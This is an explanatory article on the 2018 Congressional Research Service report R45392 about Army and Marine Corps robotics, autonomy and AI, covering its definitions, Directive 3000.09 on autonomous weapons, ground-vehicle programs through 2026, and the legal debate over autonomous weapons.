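# The 2018 Congressional Research Service Report on Army and Marine Corps Robotics, Autonomy and AI (R45392)

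## The report and the terms it uses

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (R45392) is a 43-page briefing for the United States Congress on robots and AI in the Army and the Marine Corps. It covers topics from driverless supply trucks to weapons that choose their own targets. It was published in November 2018, when the Army was about to try out robotic load carriers in two brigades and diplomats had recently met to discuss limits on autonomous weapons. Later publications from the same service contradict one of its main statements, that Pentagon policy rules out fully autonomous weapons.

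The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is an office of the Library of Congress that works only for members and committees of Congress. Congress created its forerunner in 1914 to look up facts for legislators, and in 1970 gave it its present name and a broader role in policy analysis. In an account of its own work, CRS (2011) explained that the executive branch has far more staff and information than Congress and could undermine the legislature's independence by controlling what legislators know.

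CRS analysts do not recommend legislation or policy. They describe the options and their likely effects and leave the choice to members of Congress. R45392 therefore closes with seven questions for them, on matters from recruiting to arms treaties, without prescribing answers. Some of its wording comes close to advice, such as its description of work on defenses against enemy robots as "particularly prudent".

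In January 2018 a group of current and former CRS analysts wrote to the service's director and the Librarian of Congress. They complained that on some politically sensitive subjects CRS acted as a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" and did too little to judge which of them were credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Does CRS Need to “Recalibrate Its Objectivity”?* (2018) quotes the letter. The letter predates R45392 by ten months, but its description fits much of the report. R45392 has 181 footnotes, and in places its argument consists of long quotations from think-tank papers and the defense press, with little comment on their merits. Its account of the vehicle programs relies heavily on executive-branch sources, namely Army briefings and a meeting with Marine Corps staff.

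Andrew Feickert, a specialist in military ground forces, coordinated the report. The other contributors were Lawrence Kapp, a specialist in military manpower policy; Jennifer Elsea, a legislative attorney; and Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy. The contents follow those fields fairly closely. The report defines its terms, then covers the reasons for adopting the technology, examples of Russian, Chinese, South Korean and British systems, and the American services' policies, strategies and vehicle programs. The later parts deal with personnel, the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, and finally questions for Congress.

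The first version is dated November 1, 2018. CRS had opened a public website for its reports only that September, after a change in the law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Primers, and More from CRS* (2018). An updated version followed on November 20. Its summary and all eight figures are unchanged, so any revisions are in the body or the notes.

### Why it appeared in 2018

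Since 2001 the Army and the Marine Corps had concentrated on fighting insurgents and terrorists, and had given less attention to modernizing their forces for conventional ground combat. The Defense Department changed that priority in the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which named long-term competition with China and Russia as the central challenge to American security. The department also promised broad investment in autonomy, AI and machine learning. The Army repeated the aim in its vision statement that June.

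R45392 cites the Chinese government's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in the field would rule the world. A companion report from the Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), opens with the same two examples. Such statements are better evidence of intent than of capability. R45392 also cites a Russian plan for remotely controlled and autonomous machines to make up 30 percent of the country's combat power by 2030, but notes a few paragraphs later that Russia may lack the money and the technology sector for AI.

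Companies were already automating transport, warehouses, manufacturing and health care, and the authors expected the ground forces to adapt much of that work readily. They also expected little international opposition, because these uses did not involve weapons. If machines took over enough tasks, the services might need fewer people, and Congress might spend less on pay, health care and construction. In a 2018 paper for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, Mick Ryan imagined a land battlegroup of 2030 with as few as 250 to 300 human soldiers and several thousand robots.

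The evidence for such savings was thin, and the report itself includes some evidence against them. Unmanned aircraft need shifts of operators, mechanics and intelligence analysts on the ground. A 2011 article in *Armed Forces Journal* called this the autonomy paradox, because machines that are supposed to replace people can require more people to support them. Army staff told CRS that the displacement of junior soldiers was only a "hypothesis", and that many of them would move into new jobs supporting the robots. Forecasts for the civilian economy were no more certain. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of technology experts, 48 percent expected AI and robots to destroy more jobs than they created by 2025, and 52 percent expected the reverse.

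Drones, satellites and other sensors also collected more data than analysts could review. According to a 2014 study by the research organization RAND, there were huge backlogs of images and intercepted signals, and much of the material was never reviewed. Analysts worked at several screens at once, using incompatible software from different vendors. AI could sort and combine this material, and a person would still decide what to do about it.

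The report also discusses the speed of combat under the same heading. It quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who put human processing at about one-millionth the speed of machines and predicted that emergencies too fast for human control would grow from an exception into the rule. The report's examples are drone swarms and an incoming hypersonic missile, against which a response that waits for a person may come too late. A backlog of unread images is a reason to give analysts better software, but the missile is a reason to take the human out of the decision, which bears directly on whether to build autonomous weapons.

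The oldest argument for military robots is that they can do work that is "dull, dangerous, and dirty". Bomb disposal, clearing mined routes, breaching obstacles and scouting for chemical or radioactive contamination all expose soldiers to extreme risk. A machine that does part of the job reduces that exposure even if a soldier steers it from a distance, so robots can help with very little autonomy and no advance in AI.

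### Robots, autonomy and AI

The report takes its definitions of robot and autonomy from a 2016 concept paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the US armed forces. A robot is a powered machine that can carry out a set of actions under human control, computer control or both. It needs at least a platform, software and a source of power. The definition doesn't require intelligence, so it includes the Uran-9, a small Russian robotic tank that an operator drives by remote control from up to three kilometers away.

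Autonomy is "the level of independence that humans grant a system" for a given task. The system uses that independence to sense its surroundings, plan and decide. The report describes autonomy as a spectrum, and commanders can set the degree of independence to suit the mission, the level of risk and how people and machines will work together. The same truck might follow a manned vehicle by itself along a supply road but have a driver at the wheel in a crowded town, so whether it is autonomous depends on the task.

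Robotic and autonomous systems (RAS) have a robotic element, an autonomous element or, more commonly, both. Many carry no weapon. The term's breadth is a drawback because a general statement about RAS may apply to a bomb-disposal robot, a self-driving truck and an armed vehicle that picks its own targets, which raise very different questions.

For AI the authors begin with a short definition from a 2017 paper by the engineer M. L. Cummings: the ability of a computer system to do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing images or speech and making decisions. They then print the first definition of AI in a US statute. Congress had just put it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy. Under the act, AI includes:

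- a system that works in varied and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from data and improves;
- a system, in software or hardware, that handles tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, communication or physical action;
- a system that its designers built to think or act like a human, with neural networks as one example;
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
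- a system built to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals.

A system has to meet only one item on this list to count as AI. Parts of the list come from a textbook scheme by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who sorted AI by whether it thinks or acts, and whether it does so rationally or like a human. The definition is very broad and doesn't consider whether a system can hurt anyone. In June 2018, for example, the Army hired a company to predict breakdowns in its Bradley infantry fighting vehicles, using software that looks for patterns in engine data. The item on machine learning covers that software as well as programs for finding targets.

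The report also distinguishes narrow AI from general AI, which the statute does not. Narrow AI does one kind of task and cannot apply what it has learned to related tasks. Every system in use in 2018 was narrow. General AI would show intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks, which most analysts at the time thought unlikely "for decades or longer". By late 2026 the same general-purpose models wrote software, proved long-open mathematical conjectures and answered questions on almost any subject, so systems that fit the 2018 wording had arrived within eight years.

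### Three kinds of weapon

The report takes its basic terms for weapons from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, as amended in May 2017. The directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does once the weapon is active. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which people in the field call having a human "in the loop". A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator "on the loop" watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention, leaving the human "out of the loop".

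The Squad Multi-Purpose Equipment Transport (SMET) is a small unmanned vehicle that the Army wanted for carrying a squad's supplies. According to R45392, an armed version could in theory serve as a semi-autonomous or fully autonomous weapon. Suppose a squad mounts a machine gun on one and leaves it to guard a road at night. If a soldier looks at the camera feed, picks out an approaching truck and orders the vehicle to fire on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software does the aiming. If the software picks the truck and opens fire while the soldier watches the screen, ready to press a stop button, it is a human-supervised autonomous weapon. If the soldier switches the system on and goes to sleep, it is fully autonomous, because no human judgment comes between activation and the shot.

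The gun, camera and vehicle could be identical in each case. In a simpler arrangement, teleoperation, the soldier aims and fires by remote control. The Pentagon's unmanned systems still relied heavily on teleoperation in 2018.

The directive treats a weapon that a human supervises and can stop as a type of autonomous weapon, because the machine still selects the target. Two foreign systems in R45392 show how little may separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in practice. South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border with the North, turned out in 2007 to have a fully autonomous mode. Newspapers called it an autonomous weapon, but Samsung and South Korean officials said that a human had to approve any engagement. Britain's Brimstone missile can follow a laser that a person points at the target, or it can search a set area for a type of target that people chose in advance. R45392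 classes it as semi-autonomous but says that it would be autonomous if it could loiter and had a single fire-and-forget mode.

The report unfortunately uses the label "Automated Weapon System (AWS)" for a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". Its definitions include no entry for "autonomous weapon system". A footnote attributes the wording to the Pentagon's 2012 directive, but the directive's term was "autonomous weapon system", and the Federation of American Scientists quoted the same definition under that term when the Pentagon issued the policy. The 2023 revision kept the term and made only small changes to the definition, replacing "human operator" with "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a comparison of the two texts.

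The slip looks like a careless expansion of the abbreviation AWS, but it can mislead a reader who knows the subject only from this report. Early on, the report describes "automated" weapons as a useful protection against incoming aircraft, rockets and mortar shells. Later it discusses whether the United States should develop "fully autonomous" weapons, a phrase it never defines, and treats the matter as morally fraught. A member of Congress could easily take these for separate technologies, although under the directive a defensive gun that selects and shoots down rockets by itself is already an autonomous weapon.

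## Autonomous ground vehicles: the plans of 2018 and what followed

In 2018 the Army wanted robots to carry a squad's supplies, drive trucks in convoys and scout ahead of its armored vehicles. By late 2026 only the load carrier was in regular use, and a soldier steered it by radio. In R45392 the Congressional Research Service had pointed to the main technical obstacle, which was that a vehicle crossing open country by itself has to cope with far more than a drone or a driverless car does. Navigation problems caused part of the delay, and price and changes of plan caused much of the rest.

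### Why driving cross-country is hard

An unmanned aircraft can fly with fairly simple information about its surroundings. According to a researcher quoted in R45392, it needs maps of preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, satellite coordinates for its destination, and radar to show which altitudes are clear. A driverless car needs maps too, but it also has to track every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist nearby and predict where each will be a few seconds later. It tracks them with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its computer then works out where paths could cross and decides what to do.

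A combat vehicle off the road has no lanes or signs to follow. It has to get around barbed wire, minefields and antitank ditches, and use the terrain for cover. If one route to a hill crosses a smooth meadow and another follows a dry streambed, software written for civilian driving would probably choose the meadow. An experienced tank driver would take the slower, rougher streambed if it hid the vehicle from enemy guns. To make that choice, a computer has to judge where the enemy might be and what they could see from there, as well as whether the vehicle can get through.

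Driverless cars began as a military project. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, started a program in 2004. When it ended in 2007, the cars could move only slowly around closed courses and still had accidents. Ten years later, companies competing for a huge consumer market were close to selling driverless cars, but one researcher saw "very little progress" in military vehicles. The companies had little reason to develop abilities that few car buyers need, such as crossing a minefield.

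Software for off-road driving still fell short of expectations when the Army assessed it in June 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) quotes one official's conclusion that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The Army's own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, also had problems. Even its supporters in the Army conceded that soldiers could use the first robots only for limited kinds of missions.

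The Army then gave more attention to commercial products. In August 2025 it awarded about $15.5 million to three companies, Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI, to install their driving systems on its Infantry Support Vehicles. Soldiers were to evaluate the results in May 2026 (John, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, 2025). In April 2026 the Army asked industry for a vehicle that could carry supplies to the front and bring back at least two wounded soldiers. The vehicle had to drive itself across several kinds of terrain and navigate without GPS (DefenseScoop, *Army wants unmanned ground vehicle for ‘last tactical mile’*, 2026).

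Six companies won places in that program in August 2026, and each will deliver four prototypes. Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026) quotes an Overland AI manager as saying that the company's vehicle could keep driving off-road in the "harshest conditions". An Army unit will test the prototypes in early 2027, before the Army decides on production. The official verdict of 2024 may well be out of date. Contracts and company claims can't show that, but the field trial could if the Army reports how often the vehicles got stuck or needed a person to take over.

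Ground robots can be useful in war long before anyone solves this problem. DefenseScoop reported that Ukraine's defense ministry counted more than 7,000 combat and logistics missions by ground robots in January 2026. The count doesn't separate vehicles that drove themselves from those that soldiers steered.

### What the two services planned

The Army published its strategy for robotic and autonomous systems in March 2017. The strategy had five objectives, and R45392 lists the priorities that Army leaders set under them for three periods.

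| Army objective | 2017–2020 | 2021–2030 | 2031–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase situational awareness | Better information for small units on foot | Smaller, more advanced robots and swarms | Constant reconnaissance by swarms |
| Lighten soldiers' physical and mental workload | Lighter loads for troops on foot | Exoskeletons | No separate item |
| Sustain the force | Automated ground resupply | Fully automated convoys | Cargo delivery by autonomous aircraft |
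| Help forces move and maneuver | Better route clearance | Unmanned combat vehicles | Improved unmanned combat vehicles |
| Protect the force | Better bomb-disposal robots | No separate item | No separate item |

Funding was less certain for later periods. Existing budgets partly funded the first period, the Army had requested research and procurement money for the second, and the third had only limited research funds. The list of priorities did not include cross-country navigation, although an unmanned combat vehicle would need it unless a soldier drove it remotely. The strategy did expect AI to improve off-road driving, but it set no separate objectives for AI.

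The Marine Corps strategy of June 2018 has almost the same five objectives, with "Marines" in place of "soldiers". Its near-term list repeats them. Its mid-term list has the same items as the Army's but covers 2023 to 2027, so the Marines hoped to have fully automated convoys and unmanned combat vehicles three years before the Army's deadline. For 2028 to 2032, they wanted closer teamwork between manned and unmanned systems and advances in machine learning. The shared wording suggests that the two services agreed on what they wanted, but it is weak evidence that either had worked out how long it would take.

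### The squad's load carrier

The SMET was the least ambitious of the three main vehicle programs. Several companies had already built prototypes for earlier Army projects. The Army wanted a vehicle that could carry 1,000 pounds, travel more than 60 miles in 72 hours and generate electricity for equipment and batteries. The target price was no more than $100,000. According to R45392, the Army might buy as many as 5,723, for a total of up to about $572 million. Two brigades were about to test prototypes from four companies, and the first units were due to receive production vehicles in the first half of 2021.

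In 2019 the Army chose General Dynamics Land Systems to build 624 of the vehicles for $162.4 million (Higgins and Manganaro, 2019, *Robotic 'mules' set to modernize infantry brigade combat teams*). That is about $260,000 each, more than two and a half times the target price. The contract may include parts and support, in which case the vehicle alone cost less. At $260,000 each, the full fleet of 5,723 would have cost nearly $1.5 billion.

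Army officials were pleased with the pace. They had used a flexible contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules, and had gone from requirement to award in two and a half years, while the normal process could have taken five. Production was slower. The company delivered the first 16 vehicles in November 2022, according to its release *GDLS Delivers S-MET, the US Army's 1st Robotic Infantry Support Vehicle* (ASDNews, 2022). That was more than a year and a half after the delivery date in the 2019 announcement, and about five and a half years after the Army issued the requirement.

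The vehicle does carry the 1,000 pounds. *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards* (Tricomo, 2024) describes it as "radio-controlled", so a soldier still does the navigating. A second version will carry twice as much, run more quietly and supply more power. American Rheinmetall and HDT are each building eight prototypes under contracts worth a combined $22 million. The Army plans to award a production contract in late fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and would buy up to 2,195 vehicles.

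Together with the first 624, that makes 2,819 vehicles, about half the number in the 2018 plan. HigherGov's *Robotics and Applique Systems*, a summary of the 2026 budget request, also lists 2,819 as the Army's objective. The budget line that includes SMET fell from $67.5 million in 2025 to a requested $0.5 million in 2026, but this probably isn't a cancellation. The line also pays for other robots, the Army moved one of them to a different account, and the second SMET is not due for production until 2027.

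It is less clear how much soldiers use the first version. Army Reserve researchers contacted every unit that had received one and gathered 80 responses between May and October 2025, according to *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule* (An, 2026). The researchers sorted the units into high-use and limited-use groups, so at least some SMETs apparently get little use.

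R45392 also suggested that the Army might arm the SMET. In April 2026 the 101st Airborne Division, which had tested SMET prototypes, took a different six-wheeled robot, the Hunter Wolf, to an exercise in Louisiana. DefenseScoop reported that one version hauled cargo and another carried a heavy machine gun that soldiers operated remotely.

The self-driving carriers due for trial in early 2027 do much the same job as the SMET, and American Rheinmetall and HDT are competing in both programs. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) describes the carriers as the basis for "the next generation of autonomous infantry systems" but leaves open whether they would replace the second SMET or work beside it.

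### Trucks that follow a leader

Leader-follower technology links up to three unmanned trucks to one that a soldier drives. Sensors and control kits let the unmanned trucks follow the lead truck's path, and a soldier in the lead truck manages them from a screen. The Army planned to use the technology for supply convoys on roads, where the lead driver could choose the route and deal with surprises. This avoided the hardest parts of autonomous navigation.

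For example, a convoy of 12 trucks with two soldiers in each puts 24 people on the road. With leader-follower kits, the same convoy has three crewed lead trucks and nine uncrewed followers, so it needs six people. A roadside bomb that hits a truck at random would then hit an uncrewed one three times out of four. These figures leave out escorts and mechanics, and they assume the Army trusts the followers enough to send them without safety drivers.

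In 2018, the Army planned to give 60 systems to two truck companies for a year-long trial starting in late fiscal year 2019. If the trial succeeded, limited production would begin in 2021 and full production in 2023, and the Army would have all its systems by 2027. Instead, the Army closed the development effort in 2023 and began looking for commercial driving kits, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

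The successor, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, offers settings from fully manual to fully autonomous, which convoy commanders can change to suit the mission. The Army chose Carnegie Robotics and Forterra to develop competing versions, and officials hoped to have the trucks in the fleet as soon as 2027 if budgets allowed, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). Carnegie Robotics has since won, and the Army now aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Under the old plan, production would have finished that year.

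In December 2025, however, an Army official said that the Leader-Follower program was ongoing under new management, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The official may have meant its successor, since the goal of moving supplies with fewer drivers had survived.

### The robotic combat vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) came closest to the popular idea of a robot tank. The Army wanted it as a scout and escort for the vehicle that would replace the Bradley, which had been in service since 1981. The replacement would be "optionally manned", meaning it would usually carry a crew but could do some tasks without one. Soldiers inside it would control the RCVs. R45392 raises the possibility that infantry riding in a remotely controlled carrier could be stuck under enemy fire if the link failed.

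In 2018 one soldier had to direct every movement of a single ground robot. The Army hoped that AI would eventually let one soldier control "a squadron of robots". It planned to have two prototypes of the manned vehicle and four robotic combat vehicles (RCVs) by the end of fiscal year 2019. Soldiers would test them in 2020, and the Army would test a company-sized group of 14 RCVs in 2023 and 2024.

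The plan then changed repeatedly, as the Congressional Research Service recounted in 2025. A January 2019 version had three models. The light one (up to 10 tons) would be expendable, the medium one (10 to 20 tons) would be harder to destroy, and the heavy one (20 to 30 tons) would survive as well as a crewed vehicle and defeat any known enemy armor. A year later, after the original deadline for prototypes, the Army announced contracts for four light and four medium vehicles. In August 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted that the Army was still running experiments to find out whether a purchasing program was feasible. In 2023 the Army put the light model first and deferred the medium one, and by March 2024 it had replaced all three with a single chassis.

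Companies complained that the Army was piecing together its own robot without explaining how it would buy the weapons, radios and other parts. Army officials replied that they were spreading the risk, and that the only way to make the program work was to put vehicles in the field. They expected to choose a winner from four teams in early 2025, decide on production in 2027 and equip the first unit in 2028.

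In May 2025 the Army halted development instead. An official said the Army did not want to commit to a single vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". Three months later it asked industry about a commercially based robotic vehicle with a price cap of $650,000, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Congressional Research Service read the halt as a change to a cheaper approach, whereas Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*, from November 2026, calls the RCV "cancelled". The Army still wants a robotic combat vehicle, but the program that R45392 described is over. The 2018 hope that one operator might control several vehicles was still unrealized in 2025.

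The manned vehicle program has lasted longer. The Army now calls the Bradley replacement the XM30 and has budgeted $547 million for the first 19 in fiscal year 2027, according to Army Recognition.

### Bradley repairs and Marine landings

The Army's contract to predict breakdowns in the existing Bradley shows how much easier military AI can be when it doesn't have to drive a vehicle. Uptake Technologies received $1 million for a year's work on 32 Bradleys at Fort Hood, Texas. Its software would compare readings such as engine temperature with known failures in similar machines, so that mechanics could replace a part before it broke and skip maintenance that a vehicle didn't need. R45392 notes that officials were cautious because nobody had fully tested this kind of software on military vehicles. If it worked, the Army might extend it to every Bradley.

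The Marines' Robotic Vehicle (Modular) was a tracked machine that units could fit with different equipment for clearing mines, carrying supplies, scouting, evacuating the wounded or firing weapons. It would use some AI but keep a person in control where necessary. R45392 gives no price, quantity or date for it. By August 2026 the Marines were using a different robotic carrier, American Rheinmetall's Mission Master, a company director told Breaking Defense.

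The Marines' boldest idea was the "Fully Autonomous First Wave", which R45392 describes only as a concept they were exploring. In an opposed landing, the first troops ashore face missiles, guns and obstacles at full strength. Robotic aircraft, amphibious craft and ground vehicles would instead go in first and attack those defenses, so that fewer Marines would have to take part in the riskiest stage. This would require more capable autonomy than anything else in the report, because the machines would have to cross water, beach and defended ground with no troops alongside to free a stuck vehicle.

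### Who runs the programs

In 2018 several offices shared responsibility for the Army's robots. One bought them, another worked out what soldiers needed, and the new Army Futures Command, established that July, was supposed to unify modernization. When R45392 appeared, the Army had not decided how the command would manage robotics and AI. In October the Army announced an AI task force under the command, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Marine Corps also divided the work, with separate organizations for concepts, research and purchasing. The Pentagon had just created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed up AI projects across the armed forces, but had not yet decided where to put it.

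Neither of the two new headquarters still exists. The Pentagon folded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to merge Futures Command with Training and Doctrine Command (Defense Daily, *New Memo Orders Army To Merge Futures Command And TRADOC*). Part of the merged organization became Futures and Concepts Command, which the Army activated on February 12, 2026 (Borgeson 2026, *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*).

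That name lasted eight months. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star command for unmanned and autonomous warfare across the armed forces. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM) the next day. Myers (2026) reported in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* that FASCOM is the Army's part of the new joint command. In his memo, Telle also told the Army to put a single office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems.

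*Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Army created FASCOM by renaming Futures and Concepts Command, and that a three-star general will lead it. The command's first task is to develop autonomous capabilities for a corps, a formation of several divisions. These include long-range weapons, watercraft, armored reconnaissance and obstacle breaching, so the command has taken over the problem of getting robots across ditches and minefields.

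## Directive 3000.09 and the meaning of human judgment

Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed in November 2012, contains the Pentagon's rules on how far an armed robot may choose its own targets. R45392 used the May 2017 version, in which the Department of Defense had updated only job titles and references. The directive sets conditions for fully autonomous weapons and names the officials who can approve them, but R45392 mistakenly treated it as a ban.

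### What the directive required

The directive's central requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but its practical requirements give some idea of what the Pentagon meant.

The services had to test each weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testers had to look for unexpected behavior and, after any software change, check that the safety features still worked. A weapon also had to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. For example, if a commander gave an armed drone ten minutes to destroy a radar, and the crew switched the radar off and drove it away, the drone would have to stop searching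 after ten minutes or ask its operator before going on.

The controls had to make sense to a trained operator, show the system's status, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorized or operated the weapon had to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

At the time, the directive allowed many weapons to go through the ordinary purchasing process. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, qualified, but those on unmanned vehicles had to be designed not to pick new targets if the radio link failed. Supervised autonomous weapons qualified if they defended a crewed vehicle or a manned base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but they could not select people as targets. The only other category that qualified was non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming.

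Any other weapon under the directive needed approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and again before troops received it. A ground robot that hunted enemy soldiers without supervision would have needed their approval.

### Whether the policy was a ban

R45392 quotes the directive's sentence on human judgment and adds that it has the effect of "precluding the development of fully autonomous weapons systems". Later passages refer to a directive "to have humans in the loop" and to the Pentagon's insistence on a "man in the loop". This reading doesn't fit the directive's approval procedure, which tells three senior officials what to check before approving an autonomous weapon and would be unnecessary if such weapons were prohibited.

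The report also contradicts itself. It quotes a 2018 Pentagon roadmap, which warned that a treaty could severely limit the development of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). That warning would have been pointless if Pentagon policy already ruled them out, and the CRS analysts accordingly conclude that "future DOD development of LAWS is possible". The legal chapter is also more careful, noting that critics' reactions may depend on which levels of judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate. Several specialists wrote the report, which may explain the inconsistency.

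The US government explained the word "appropriate" in a paper dated August 28, 2018, two months before R45392 appeared. The paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), called it "a flexible term" and rejected a single level of judgment for every context. The right level could vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. R45392 does not mention the paper, though it mentions a UN meeting on autonomous weapons held the same week.

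The primer, which CRS last updated in March 2026, states that "U.S. policy does not prohibit the development or employment of LAWS." It explains that human judgment over the use of force requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't require them to control it manually. According to CRS's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must therefore assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

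For example, a commander might study a stretch of desert, confirm that only enemy armor is there, and launch a weapon that finds and destroys tanks in that area for the next hour. Nobody approves the individual shots. This could still satisfy the directive if the senior officials had accepted the design, because the commander exercised judgment before the launch.

The 2026 papers describe a later revision of the directive, but that revision does not justify the 2018 reading. The sentence on human judgment is nearly identical in both versions, and the approval route already existed in 2017. When the revision came out, an official quoted by Breaking Defense called it "not a major policy change" and explained that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

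General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the misreading some support when he testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017 for reappointment. "I am an advocate for keeping the restriction," Selva told the senators, adding that it was unreasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He was expressing a preference about what policy should be, and the directive's conditions are themselves a restriction, but anyone who hears a general defend "the restriction" in those terms will probably conclude that a ban exists.

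That preference mattered because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could block any weapon that needed senior review, and approval would have been hard to get while the vice chairman publicly opposed the idea. R45392 would have been accurate if it had reported only that Pentagon leaders did not want such weapons in 2018.

Many people in the military have made the same mistake. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones and said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorize each engagement. The article calls this "simply wrong". In June 2026, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, still reported a Defense Department official's assurance that the directive always keeps a human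 operator in the loop. Members of Congress who want such a rule could easily believe that the directive already contains it.

### A sentry gun and a missile

R45392 takes its accounts of South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun and Britain's Brimstone missile largely from a 2018 book by Paul Scharre. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The directive doesn't bind South Korea or Britain, but both weapons are good tests of its categories.

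The SGR-A1 reportedly cost $200,000 and carried a machine gun or a grenade launcher. Its sensors detected heat and motion, and it could challenge an intruder over an audio or video link. In its fully autonomous mode, with a soldier watching who could stop it, the gun would be a supervised autonomous weapon. An American version would have needed senior approval for that mode, because the directive's exemption never covered weapons that select people, and the gun's purpose is to stop people crossing the border. Guarding a manned border post would otherwise seem to be an exempt use.

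Under the 2017 directive, whether a weapon needed review depended on how the military intended to use it, so an assurance like South Korea's, that a human approves every shot, might have been enough to avoid review. In the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense listed weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes among those that need approval, so a promise to leave the autonomous mode off would now be less likely to exempt a weapon.

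The Brimstone is harder to classify. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, so it probably doesn't apply to the missile's laser-guided mode. When the missile searches an area for a preset type of target, R45392's label "semi-autonomous" fits the 2017 text only if the crew has selected a "specific target group", a term the directive did not define.

Under the directive's 2023 revision, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If a crew has seen six tanks on a road and sets the search area so tightly that the missile is unlikely to find anything else, the crew has selected the group and the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew only suspects that there are tanks somewhere in a valley and sends the missile to hit any it finds, the missile selects the targets and is autonomous.

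R45392 treats the ability to loiter as part of what would make the Brimstone autonomous. Loitering would make the missile more likely to come across targets the crew never saw, but the 2023 definition doesn't require it. The question also matters for American weapons, since R45392 describes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as a similar system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the Pentagon still needed to tighten its definitions, including the one for target groups.

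### The legal argument

Any weapon the Pentagon approves must also comply with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how wars may be fought. Critics doubt that a fully autonomous weapon could comply. Their first objection concerns distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

Identifying a lawful target takes more than recognizing a uniform or a tank. A house becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. It may lose that status an hour later, and an attacker in doubt must treat it as civilian. An attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and must spare enemy soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. To recognize a surrender, a machine would have to interpret posture and gestures in changing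 light and work out whether the soldier was pretending. The philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom R45392 cites, considers this a formidable technical problem.

The next difficulty is proportionality, the rule that an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers have no formula for weighing a destroyed command post against dead bystanders, and the answer can change during a battle. The legal scholar Markus Wagner questioned whether programmers could put either rule into digital form. He also argued that a court can't deter or punish a robot, so someone else has to answer for an unlawful attack.

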